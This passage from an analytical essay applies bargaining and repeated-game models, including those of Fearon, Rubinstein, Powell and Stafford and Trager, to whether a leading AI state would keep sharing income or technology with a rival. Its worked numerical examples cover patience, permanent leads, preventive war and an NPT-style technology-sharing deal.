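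Fearon also reads the early Cold War arms race as a war of attrition. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not "cheaply" give up the bargaining power this gave it. That is an argument for paying for the arms race now to get better terms later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials in this period preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. Dulles's memo records one official's view and can't settle which reading is right. If Evangelista is right, hard bargaining did not delay a deal, because there was no achievable deal that most American officials wanted.

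Trade talks fit the model better, because everyone wanted an agreement. The Kennedy Round under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ended in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. Until then the American negotiators had reason to hold back their final offer in case Europe conceded more. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that both sides held out because they expected the result to bind them for a long time, which made the terms worth fighting over.

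The evidence is weakest on patience itself, since nobody can observe a government's discount rate. Fearon uses the expected length of an agreement as a rough substitute. Governments quickly settle short-lived arrangements such as joint intervention in currency markets, while border disputes, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, can last for generations. But borders are also harder to divide than money and stir more feeling at home, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of patience. Fearon calls it a preliminary assessment and says that other causes, such as complexity and domestic politics, also delay talks.

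The same logic limits what anyone can infer from the lack of an announced plan for dividing AI income in the US–China dialogue. Fearon would expect vague statements if both countries thought that no payment deal would hold, but he would also expect a long silence if each were waiting for the other to move first.

Short agreements should be easier to reach, since less is at stake in each one. Third parties also help, because in talks among several countries the others may sign without a state that holds out. The Netherlands, for example, would have less room to hold out for a large share of AI income if Japan could supply the same chipmaking machines.

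### What the leader signs and what it will pay

Money is easier to divide than a border, so the leader and the follower could look for a compromise between 25 and 40. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of this kind of bargaining. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it makes its own proposal in the next round, and the two sides can keep alternating without limit.

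Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a short proof that only one division survives. The key is that a side can't credibly refuse an offer that is worth more than what it would get by waiting. Let x be the share of the surplus that the leader keeps when it proposes, and y the share that the follower keeps when it proposes. The leader need offer only what the follower would get next round, discounted to today, so x = 1 − δ_F·y. Likewise y = 1 − δ_L·x. Solving the two together gives

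x = (1 − δ_F) / (1 − δ_L·δ_F).

The first proposer keeps a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. The other side accepts at once. When the two are equally patient, with a shared discount factor δ, the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ), which approaches half as δ approaches 1.

In the baseline game, the leader gains 50 a round and the follower bears a cost of 20, so the surplus is 30. With both discount factors at 0.9, a leader that proposes first keeps 15.8 under Rubinstein's division and pays the follower 34.2, well inside the range of enforceable payments. If the two are equally patient and the leader proposes first, the payment under Rubinstein's division is enforceable whenever any payment is.

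This link does not hold when the two sides are unequally patient. Suppose the leader's discount factor is 0.75, perhaps because its president faces an election soon, and the follower's is 0.95. The leader then keeps 0.05/0.2875 of the surplus, or about 5.2, and agrees to pay about 44.8. But a leader will pay at most δ_L·b, which is 37.5 here, so it would sign the agreement, take the follower's cooperation in the first round and not pay.

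An impatient leader agrees to a generous payment because it is in a hurry to start, but it won't keep paying because it puts little weight on later gains. When the leader's discount factor is 0.75, a gap between what it agrees to pay and what it will keep paying appears once the follower's discount factor passes about 0.85. So a follower should be wary of unusually good terms from a leader in a hurry.

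If both sides understand this, they will bargain only over payments the leader would actually make. The follower can then ask for at most 37.5 when its turn comes, so the leader can satisfy it today with 36.6. That is about 8 a round less than the 44.8 the follower might have been promised, but it would receive the money.

These figures assume that each side discounts as much between two offers as between two payments, so a refusal delays agreement by a full round. If the parties made offers and payments every quarter, with the same yearly discount factors, the leader would sign for about 45.3 a year and could be trusted with up to 46.5, which would close the gap. Making offers more often while keeping payments yearly would not close it.

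In Rubinstein's model, patient bargainers who can propose any split agree immediately, which also counts against Fearon. He accepts that this is the usual result when each side knows what the other wants, but replies that uncertainty can bring the delay back. Peter Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* explains why with a buyer and a seller. A seller who would gain little from the sale loses little by waiting, so waiting shows that she can't accept a low price in a way that just saying so wouldn't. A follower that claims its chip-machine makers would lose heavily by giving up sales to the leader's rival may likewise have to prove it by delaying agreement.

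Rubinstein's single answer also depends on nothing else happening while the parties talk. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the two sides play an ordinary game in every round that ends without agreement, and found that many outcomes can then be equilibria. The leader and the follower would be in this position, since the leader could tighten export controls during the talks and the follower could keep selling to the rival. So 44.8 is only a benchmark for what an impatient leader might sign.

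### Trading early money for late money

Differences in patience can also make a deal better for both sides. Suppose the leader, with δ_L = 0.75, asks the follower, with δ_F = 0.95, to wait a round for 10 of its payment. The leader would pay up to 13.3 next round instead of 10 now, and the follower would accept anything above 10.5, so both gain if they settle on 12.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that players with different discount factors can reach combined payoffs that equally patient players cannot, if the impatient side takes more of its gains early and the patient side takes more later. Fujishige and Chen (2013) added that a longer horizon generally makes more of these trades possible. On this account, a long relationship gives the two states a larger total to divide, but also more to disagree about.

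In the baseline game, a constant payment of 30 is worth 80 to the leader in today's terms and 200 to the follower. If the leader instead pays nothing in the first round and 37.5 in every later one, the leader's total rises to 87.5 and the follower's to 312.5. Both states would keep to this plan, because the later payments are exactly at the leader's limit and the follower gains a lot by waiting.

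Both would gain even more if the leader paid nothing for two rounds and 45 from then on, which would give the leader a total of 98.75 and the follower about 412. But the leader would not pay in the third round, because it could take 50 by cheating and would have only 20 of future gains to protect. Lehrer and Pauzner proved more generally that many plans that would leave both players better off than having no deal cannot be equilibria, however patient the players are, as long as one remains less patient than the other.

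This complicates the advice that a follower should seek large payments at the start, because early payments are the most expensive for an impatient leader. A follower facing such a leader has to choose between larger payments later and smaller but safer payments at the start.

Unequal patience may even make the terms easier to settle. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, an experiment on repeated games where players must coordinate on one of several outcomes, even small differences in discounting sharply reduced the number of failures. The players had an obvious rule to follow, that the less patient one gets the higher payoff first. When the differences were large, players often traded early payoffs for late ones. This is some evidence against long standoffs between unequally patient states, though players in these coordination games are not tempted to take the other's contribution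 and leave. Governments would also have to know which of them was less patient.

### Bargaining again every year

In Fearon's model, states fight once over terms that will bind them from then on. A government could instead reopen the terms every year, but then last year's concession might become this year's starting point. Harry Pei, an economist at Northwestern University, studied this case, and his result is the best reply to the view that patience leads to conflict.

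In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025), two players divide a new unit of surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or commit publicly, at a small cost, to a demand of at least half. If both commit and their demands add up to more than the whole unit, the surplus for that period is lost. If only one commits, that player gets what it demanded. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division that took effect. A lopsided split can therefore last a long time, and winning one is worth more the more patient the players are.

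Pei proves that when players are very patient and the cost of committing is very small, there are nevertheless equilibria in which both demand exactly half in almost every period, so almost nothing is wasted. Patience helps because it makes players guard against bad precedents. A player that stays flexible risks a split that could leave it with nothing for years, so both nearly always commit to half. A player that demands everything will then almost certainly face a committed opponent and lose that year's surplus. In the benchmark where today's division has no effect on later ones, players never commit to a moderate demand.

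An even split of the baseline surplus would mean a payment of 35, which would be sustainable if the leader's discount factor is at least 0.7 and the follower's is at least 0.571.

But the result rests on several assumptions. Both players have the same discount factor, so it does not cover the leader at 0.75 and the follower at 0.95. Both also value income in the same way, with each extra unit counting for less than the one before, which makes an equal split the efficient one. A very rich leader and a much poorer follower would not fit this assumption. Any division the players reach also takes effect automatically, so neither can promise half and then fail to pay.

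Pei shows only that such equilibria exist. The same model also has wasteful equilibria, in which players hold to fair demands because they fear that any lopsided split would lead to ruinous conflict. In related models by other economists, patience makes equal division impossible, or the proposer takes everything. Pei's result therefore shows that patient states can avoid a long fight over terms, but not that they would.

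Pei's model also has no way for either player to become stronger over time. A leader whose bargaining position improves every year has less reason to treat last year's even split as a precedent.

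## The view that a lasting lead ends the sharing

A leader's position could improve until it needs nothing more from the follower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies this to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. But once one has won, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, there will "no longer be incentive for the 'winner' to share power", so they want the two states to make a binding deal before then. On this view, without such a deal, sharing stops when the lead becomes permanent, and states that see this coming may never start sharing.

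Technological leads usually shrink as others copy the leader. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why a lead in AI might not. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, so a one-year lead could equal ten years of progress at the old pace. The leader might also reach resources in space first and, by building industry there, turn a temporary lead into a huge material advantage without attacking anyone. They add that star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely, though they know of no standard discussion of that question.

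A lasting lead could remove either of two reasons to share. The leader may no longer need the follower's cooperation, for instance because it can build its own chip-making machines. It may also stop worrying that it will one day fall behind.

### An end that both states can see

To illustrate the first reason, suppose the leader in the baseline game gradually learns to do without the follower, so that its gain from cooperation falls by 10% a year from 50 in year 0. The gain is still 50 × 0.9⁸ = 21.5 in year 8, but only 19.4 in year 9, which is less than the 20 the follower loses by cooperating.

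From year 9 on, no payment can satisfy both states. Year 8 is therefore a known final year, and the deal unravels backward from there, as any deal with a known end does. The two states cannot reach a deal even in year 0, when cooperation would create a surplus of 30. Over the nine years, they forgo a total surplus of about 126.

The discount factor appears nowhere in this argument, so no amount of patience saves the deal.

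Now suppose neither state knows when the sharing will end. Each year there is a 10% chance of a breakthrough that lets the leader do without the follower for good. Otherwise, the next year is like this one. After a breakthrough the leader earns the same whether or not it has cheated, so by cheating it risks only its gains from sharing before then. If both discount factors are 0.9, a gain from sharing next year is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the same gain now, where the first 0.9 is the discount factor and the second is the chance that the relationship still exists. The cap on the payment is 0.81 × 50 = 40.5, and the floor is 20/0.81 = 24.7.

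This relationship lasts ten years on average, about as long as the one with the known decline, but it can sustain a wide range of payments while the other can sustain none. How much the uncertainty protects the deal depends on the yearly chance of a breakthrough.

| Yearly chance that the leader stops needing the follower | Effective discount factor | Payments that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 22.2 to 45 |
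| 10% | 0.81 | 24.7 to 40.5 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 27.8 to 36 |
| 30% | 0.63 | none |

The chance that the leader stops needing the follower probably won't stay constant, since each advance in AI may bring the next one closer. If both states know that this chance will rise above 30% by some date and stay there, no deal can hold after that date, and earlier deals unravel too. A random ending therefore helps sustain a deal only while the states can believe that the leader may go on needing the follower.

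Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation can survive a known ending if a single round has several equilibria and each player prefers some of them to others. Players can then reward good behaviour with a better equilibrium in the last round and punish cheating with a worse one. The baseline game has only one equilibrium per round, so its players cannot do this.

But suppose the two states will still have to choose technical standards for AI systems in the year after the deal ends. Each gains 30 if both adopt a common standard, and nothing if either keeps its own. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither state gains by adopting the common standard alone. The states can therefore agree in advance to adopt it only if neither cheats on the deal. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state that cheated in the deal's last year would lose 27 in present value, so the leader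 would pay up to 27 and the follower would bear its cost of 20. But the punishment hurts both states, so the temptation to forgive weakens this threat too.

### When the lead can change hands

The leader may also share as a form of insurance, because it could be behind one day. Narayana Kocherlakota (1996) studied this kind of insurance between two people whose incomes vary at random and who can leave the arrangement at any time. Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul (2000) applied similar reasoning to two political parties. The party in power decides how to divide a fixed sum, and it may leave its rival a share because the rival will probably govern later.

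A simple example shows how much sharing depends on how long a lead lasts. Each round, one of two states wins 100 and the other wins nothing. Both states have the same discount factor δ, and each state's benefit is the square root of its income, so an income of 100 gives a benefit of 10 and an income of 50 gives 7.07. An equal-shares rule requires the winner to hand over half. If a winner ever keeps everything, the two states stop sharing for good.

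Suppose first that a coin toss picks the winner afresh each round. A winner that shares gets 7.07 a round for ever. A winner that keeps everything gets 10 now and an average of 5 in each later round, so it shares if

7.07/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 7.07 ≥ 10 − 5δ, so **δ must be at least 0.586**.

Now let each winner repeat with probability 0.9. Write W for the total value, without sharing, of being this round's winner, and L for the value of being the loser. Then

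W = 10 + δ(0.9W + 0.1L) and L = δ(0.1W + 0.9L).

Adding the two equations gives W + L = 10/(1 − δ), and subtracting them gives W − L = 10/(1 − 0.8δ). Averaging these gives W = 5/(1 − δ) + 5/(1 − 0.8δ). The winner shares if 7.07/(1 − δ) is at least W, which requires δ to be at least 0.876.

If the lead is permanent, a winner that keeps everything gets 10 in every round, and one that shares gets 7.07. Sharing is then worse for the winner, however patient it is.

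| Chance that the winner repeats | Average length of a lead | Discount factor needed for equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 0.586 |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.876 |
| 0.95 | 20 rounds | 0.934 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.986 |
| 1 | for ever | none |

States that are not patient enough for equal shares can still agree on unequal ones. With a 0.9 chance that the winner repeats and a discount factor of 0.8, the winner will hand over at most about 28 out of 100. With a 0.99 chance and a discount factor of 0.9, it will hand over less than 3. Kocherlakota also found partial sharing, between full insurance and none. In the best arrangements, the division stays where it is until one side would rather leave than honour it, then moves just far enough to keep that side in. So as the lead lengthens, the follower's share shrinks gradually, and it reaches zero only when the leader is certain of staying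 ahead.

These thresholds depend on the assumption that extra income is worth less to a richer state. If each unit were worth the same at any level of income, as it might be to a government trying to outspend a rival, the winner would not keep sharing equally even under the coin toss. It would average 50 a round in later rounds with or without the agreement, and would gain an extra 50 by keeping this round's income. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a sure 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them, which assumes that governments do not value income this way.

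### A follower that acts first

A follower that expects the payments to stop could fight as well as withhold its cooperation. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided. One of his explanations is that a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will not exploit its strength later.

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. However long they expect to be neighbours, the threat of retaliation cannot deter a shot in the back, because the victim would be dead. The trigger strategies of the baseline game likewise work only if cheating leaves the other side able to respond.

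He then considers a state that is about to become much stronger. Its rival may attack now, even if it does not expect to be attacked later, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". This can happen even when both states have full information and dislike war.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) turned this into a general condition. Suppose AI brings in an income of 1 a round, and both states have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. If they fight, the winner takes the stream for good, but the fighting destroys a fifth of it. With even odds, each state can expect 0.5 × 8 = 4 from fighting now. Next round, better AI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%, so the leader could then expect 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from fighting.

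The leader would like to avoid a fight by promising the follower half of the stream, worth 5. But from next round on, the leader will never settle for less than 7.2, so the follower can count on at most 2.8 from then on, which is worth 2.52 today. Even if the leader also gives up this round's entire income, its offer is worth only 3.52. The follower fights because it can expect 4 from doing so.

In Powell's notation, B is the value of everything there is to divide, and M₁ and M₂ are what each state can secure by fighting. State 1 is the one that is becoming stronger. Peaceful bargaining fails at time t if

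δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures how much stronger state 1 is about to become, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, these are 2.48 and 2.

The outcome depends on how fast the leader's odds of winning rise. If they rise by the same amount over four rounds instead of one, the most the leader can credibly offer at the start is worth about 5.3, and the two can stay at peace. The follower's share still shrinks. Once the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the follower can expect only 8% of the original stream from fighting, and the leader 72%. Staying at peace saves the remaining 20%, so the follower ends up with between 8% and 28%, depending on how they split that saving. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would be the fast case, and a modest lift to economic growth would be much closer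 to the slow one.

A patient follower is more likely to fight over a fast jump because it cares more about the years when it will be weak. At a discount factor of 0.6, the same jump to 90% would not cause a fight, because this round's income alone is worth as much to the follower as its chance of winning.

History gives this view some support. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon also notes that German leaders accepted the risk of a general war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. That war had other causes too, so it is better evidence of how leaders reason than of how large a shift in power it takes to make them fight.

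Several writers expect something similar over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay based on Fearon's paper, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because rivals would disable the AI projects of any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance, so no state would try. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND project, Mazarr replies that this threat isn't credible.

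Whether rivals can disable the leader's data centres matters for sharing as well as for peace. If they can, the leader has a lasting reason to keep paying them, but if they cannot, it may be able to stop much sooner.

### What RAND's models of the race assume

The American research organisation RAND has published two game-theoretic studies of the race to AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. In the model, exactly one will build AGI first. Accelerating improves a country's odds of being first, but it exposes both to harms such as losing control of the system.

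Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 10, and the shared cost is 10. A country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates has a 30% chance of being first. If both keep the normal pace, each can expect 55. A country that accelerates alone can expect 63, and if both accelerate, each can expect 45. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both accelerate.

If each country believes that the winner will hand over 25, the winner keeps 75, the loser ends up with 35, and a country that accelerates alone can expect only 53. Neither country then has a reason to accelerate if it thinks the other won't. But the winner would have to hand over the 25 after the race, when the loser has no restraint left to offer in return. If neither country believes the promise, the prisoner's dilemma returns. The expected end of sharing could therefore make the race more dangerous long before any transfer is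 due.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, both accelerate from the start, by the same backward reasoning as in the baseline game. If AGI has a fixed probability of arriving each round, restraint can hold. Suppose both countries plan to accelerate for good once either has cheated, and each country's gains from ordinary AI progress are the same at either pace. With the illustrative figures and a 10% chance of AGI each round, cheating has an expected value of 0.1 × 63 + 0.9 × 45 = 46.8, which is less than the 55 from restraint. Restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI each round is below about 56%.

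Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, when winning is not worth much more than losing, and when the shared danger is large. Each country must also be able to tell whether the other is cheating. Abraham and colleagues list several simplifications, including a fixed chance of AGI arriving, though that chance might rise as knowledge accumulates. Because the game ends once someone builds AGI, their model explains why rivals might hold back beforehand, but includes nothing that would make the winner share the gains afterwards.

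The second RAND study, by Root, found that repeated play makes the rivalry less stable. Root also adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the competition worse. Only one extension, a build-up of shared risks such as misuse or AI systems that escape human control, may make cooperation possible, and even then the cooperation is about keeping the technology from spreading.

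The two studies seem to disagree about repetition, but they cover different dangers. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that has been cheated can always respond unless AGI has already arrived. The possibility of a first strike would make a race more like Fearon's gunslinger example, in which one side may not survive to punish the other.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute the starting point. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. The states would then face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers joint restraint to racing as long as it trusts the other to hold back. Abraham and colleagues find the same dilemma when the shared danger outweighs the advantage of being first. In that case, the state that would lose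 the race would hold back without a promised payment if it were confident that its rival was doing the same.

### Leaders that can still lose, or still need help

The best reply to this view is that few leads are likely to be as secure as it requires. The table of thresholds shows that a lead lasting ten rounds on average still allows equal shares between states with a discount factor of 0.9. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that lagging developers may benefit from the first mover's work, possibly enough to make coming second better. If so, leads in AI may change hands as they do in many other technologies.

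But the leader acts on its own estimate of how long it will stay ahead, which could be wrong. Suppose the true chance of keeping the lead each round is 0.9, but the leader thinks it is 0.99. At a discount factor of 0.9, it will hand over less than 3 out of 100, when with a correct estimate it would hand over half. Governments that have just made a breakthrough may be especially prone to overestimating how long their lead will last.

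The leader could also go on needing the follower. The deal in the baseline game unravels only if the value of cooperation eventually falls below its cost. If that value falls from 50 to 25 and stays there, a payment of about 22.3 can still be sustained at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, the value has to stay above 31.25 for a deal to hold. In the long run, the follower's restraint may remain valuable even if nothing it produces does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up the development of new weapons, including engineered pathogens, and a leader might keep paying others not to build them. But its superior AI might protect it well enough that it no longer needs to pay.

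MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another reason for hope. AI could make the world so rich that a smaller share of the total would be worth more to a state than the chance of winning all of it in a contest. This argument works best before the contest, because a state that has already won can keep everything. After that, abundance makes generosity a smaller sacrifice. Suppose the leader has an income of 1,000 and the follower has 10, and each state's benefit is the logarithm of its income. A leader that cares only one-twentieth as much about the follower's benefit as about its own would still give away about 38, nearly four times the follower's income. Unravelling does not threaten the gift, because the leader gives it without being forced to, but a later government that cared less could stop.

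Fearon describes one remedy that doesn't depend on goodwill. A state that is growing stronger can give its rival some of the sources of its strength, which reduces the rival's reason to attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains. The equivalent for AI would be for the leader to give the follower some of the technology itself.

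## The view that states should share technology rather than money

A follower that takes cash falls further behind each year, so it loses bargaining power while the payments arrive. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes that the leader instead share discoveries if the follower stops racing for the most powerful systems. Because the follower never falls further behind, it can always go back to racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep sharing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and checks that they aren't building weapons with it.

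### A race with accidents

Two states hold stocks of AI knowledge, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. In every round, each state chooses whether to do research, which costs 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. Research also has a fixed chance of causing an accident, such as a new system doing unforeseen damage when first deployed. An accident hurts both states, whichever one caused it.

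One discovery will eventually be *transformative AI* (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. Neither state knows how far off TAI is, and each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being it. The state that reaches TAI first receives a benefit in every later round, while the other suffers a loss.

Each ordinary discovery also yields a fixed benefit per round. A state keeps the whole benefit if it alone has the discovery, and the two states split it equally if both have it. At the end of each round, the leader decides how much of its knowledge to share.

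Under Stafford and Trager's deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If either state cheats, both return to racing permanently, which is the trigger strategy of the baseline game. The leader gains because it is sure to reach TAI first. The follower gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state experiments.

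In one of their examples, a discovery yields 0.9 a round. Passing it on therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later round and raises the follower's by the same amount. At their discount factor of 0.95, that stream is worth 9. It resembles a permanent income that the leader cannot cut off.

The leader never shares TAI itself, and the game ends once somebody reaches it. The model therefore explains how sharing could last until the breakthrough, but not why the winner would share the gains from TAI afterwards.

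### Why cash payments fail

A large first payment to keep the follower out of the race works only if smaller ones follow. In the baseline game, the follower loses 20 a round by staying out, or 200 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, so both states would gain from a single payment of 250 if the follower then stayed out. But once the follower has the money, it gains 20 a round by racing again, and the leader has no further payments to withhold.

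Regular payments fix that problem but create another. The leader keeps making discoveries while the follower makes none, so the follower's threat to resume racing worries the leader less each time, and the leader will pay less. Eventually the follower is too far behind to race, and the leader can stop paying without provoking a race. The follower would rather start racing before then, the leader expects this, and the deal unravels as one with a known final year does.

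Whether payments can be sustained depends heavily on how likely the relationship is to end in any one round, as it does with a breakthrough that lets the leader do without the follower. Suppose both states in the baseline game have a discount factor of 0.95, and one more discovery would leave the follower too far behind to matter. If the leader has a 40% chance of making that discovery each round, no payment can be sustained. If the chance is 5%, payments between about 22 and 45 can be.

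Stafford and Trager likewise find that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably a long way off, sharing knowledge works and paying money does not. They also find cases in which only money works. Paying money has the advantage that the gap between leader and follower widens, which makes a later race less likely even if something tempts the follower to race again.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

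If ordinary discoveries are worth fairly little, a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead. A distant follower has little chance of winning, so it should accept a deal or drop out without one. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

When ordinary discoveries are worth more, a distant follower keeps researching to get their benefits, even if it has almost no chance of reaching transformative AI first. The leader then has less reason to share technology with the follower, because the leader will probably win anyway. A follower that is very close would rather try to overtake the leader. A deal is therefore possible only when the follower is neither too far behind nor too close, which is called the Goldilocks effect.

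In their example, each state has a 0.4 chance of a discovery per round of research, and each discovery has a 0.1 chance of being TAI. Winning gives a payoff of 1 per round and losing gives −4. The expected damage from accidents is 0.25 for each round of research that either state does. The follower breaks the deal if it is one discovery behind, both states keep the deal if the gap is two, and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more.

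Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. The follower always accepts a deal once it is far enough behind, but the leader accepts only while the follower is close enough to threaten it. If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by only 1 a round, the leader breaks the deal whatever the gap between them. Raising the stakes makes the leader worry about more distant followers, until there is some gap at which both accept a deal. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, however, the states race at every gap.

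On this account, a rival a few months behind the leader may be too close to accept a deal, and a state with no serious AI programme may be too far behind to be offered one. The view therefore suits the states in between better than the world as a whole.

Hopeless laggards also may not drop out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind in a simplified race took more risks with safety than those ahead. This result came from exploratory analysis after both preregistered hypotheses had failed, so it needs repeating. Still, a leader that counted on a desperate rival to give up would be taking a risk.

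### What patience changes

The model gives both states the same discount factor. Its payoffs show how that factor affects them when the follower is too far behind to have a real chance of developing TAI.

With the numbers above, a round of research costs such a follower 1, plus 0.25 in expected accident damage. It brings a 0.4 chance of a discovery worth 0.45 in every later round. Research is therefore worthwhile if

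0.4 × 0.45 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.25,

which requires **δ to be at least about 0.87**. A less patient follower drops out, and the leader can stop sharing without starting a race. Patience thus gives a distant follower bargaining power, because it makes the threat to go on researching believable.

In this case, the leader breaks the deal however patient it is. If it withholds a discovery it owes, the follower starts researching and learns, on average, about as fast as it would have under the deal. The leader ends up about one discovery further ahead, which is worth 0.45 a round to it. Accidents from the follower's research lower the leader's payoff by only 0.25 a round, and they stop when TAI arrives. The gain is larger than the loss and lasts at least as long. The leader would keep sharing only if the accidents lowered its payoff by at least 0.45 a round.

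In a closer race, patience matters to both states because the prize is far off. With one state researching, TAI takes 25 rounds on average. A payoff of 1 on its arrival is worth 0.43 today at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.26 at 0.9. More patience should therefore act like higher stakes. The leader would be readier to share with a more distant follower, and a close follower would be less willing to give up the race, so the range of gaps at which sharing works would shift outward.

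### When one side cannot check the other

Stafford and Trager also test whether the deal needs good monitoring. In one extension of their model, the follower can do research in secret, but using its discoveries or having an accident would expose it. For some parameter values the follower gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. But cheating doesn't benefit the follower when, for instance, TAI is many rounds away or accidents are frequent and severe. The follower may prefer not to cheat even if it could never be caught, because it saves the cost of research and still receives the leader's older discoveries.

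In the other extension, the follower cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule, and a missed delivery ends the deal. Bad luck alone can cause a missed delivery. If the leader starts two discoveries ahead, has a 0.4 chance of a new one each round and must deliver every third round, there is a 1% chance that it finds nothing in the first nine rounds and has nothing left to deliver in the ninth. The follower can't tell this from cheating. Stafford and Trager nevertheless find that such a deal can hold if TAI is unlikely to come from any one discovery and the chance and value of ordinary discoveries are both moderate.

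In each extension, only one state can hide something from the other. Neither extension covers a deal in which the follower can hide research and the leader can hide discoveries at the same time, which is closer to what two rival governments would face. Both sets of results also come from numerical calculations over chosen values, so they prove that the deals in the extensions are possible, but not that they are common.

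It is also hard to decide what counts as one discovery. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises Stafford and Trager for treating knowledge as an amount that one side can hand to the other, rather than as evidence and a framework for interpreting it. They suggest that an agreement could require the leader to release all its research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Releasing all research up to a date would be simpler to check, but the recipient may not be able to make a training method work from a paper without help from the engineers who developed it.

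### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and states with nuclear weapons agreed to help them with civilian nuclear technology. In the analogy, civilian technology corresponds to ordinary AI discoveries and the bomb corresponds to transformative AI (TAI).

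By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Several were close to having the bomb, and American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some could build one within a decade. The superpowers revised the text from the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV of the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

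Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers made concessions because several states posed a real threat, and most other states signed because they were not close to building a weapon and wanted help with nuclear energy. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

Historians dispute how much of a bargain this was. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the United States did not consider itself committed to providing aid when it ratified the treaty, and that it also helped some states outside it. Contributors to a 2015 H-Diplo/ISSF forum describe the two superpowers as colluding to stop the spread of weapons, and not for noble reasons. Alliances and security guarantees also kept states from building bombs, so nobody can attribute the low number of nuclear-armed states to civilian aid alone. However, Stafford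 and Trager cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found in 2020 that the prospect of civilian technology did persuade some states to join. This happened after India's 1974 nuclear test led most major suppliers to make aid conditional on membership of non-proliferation agreements.

The treaty also shows a limit to the follower's threat. It obliges the nuclear powers to give up their weapons eventually but sets no date, and they still have them. The other states' ability to leave the treaty and build bombs may have helped to keep civilian aid flowing, but it has not been enough to make the nuclear powers disarm.

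### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

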